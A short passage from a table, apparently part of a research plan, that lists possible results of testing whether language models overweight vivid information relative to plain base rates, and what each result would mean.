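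| A vivid base rate gets more weight than a plain one | Vividness increases the influence of any information, including good statistics |
| The effect disappears when the model reasons first | The model can weigh the evidence correctly but doesn't do so in quick answers |
| The effect appears with only a few of the sentence pairs | The model is responding to particular words, not to vividness |
| The effect is clear in some models and absent in others | The finding applies to those models, not to language models in general |
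| There is no effect, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out one as large as people's | Vivid wording matters less to these models than to people, at least for this kind of question |
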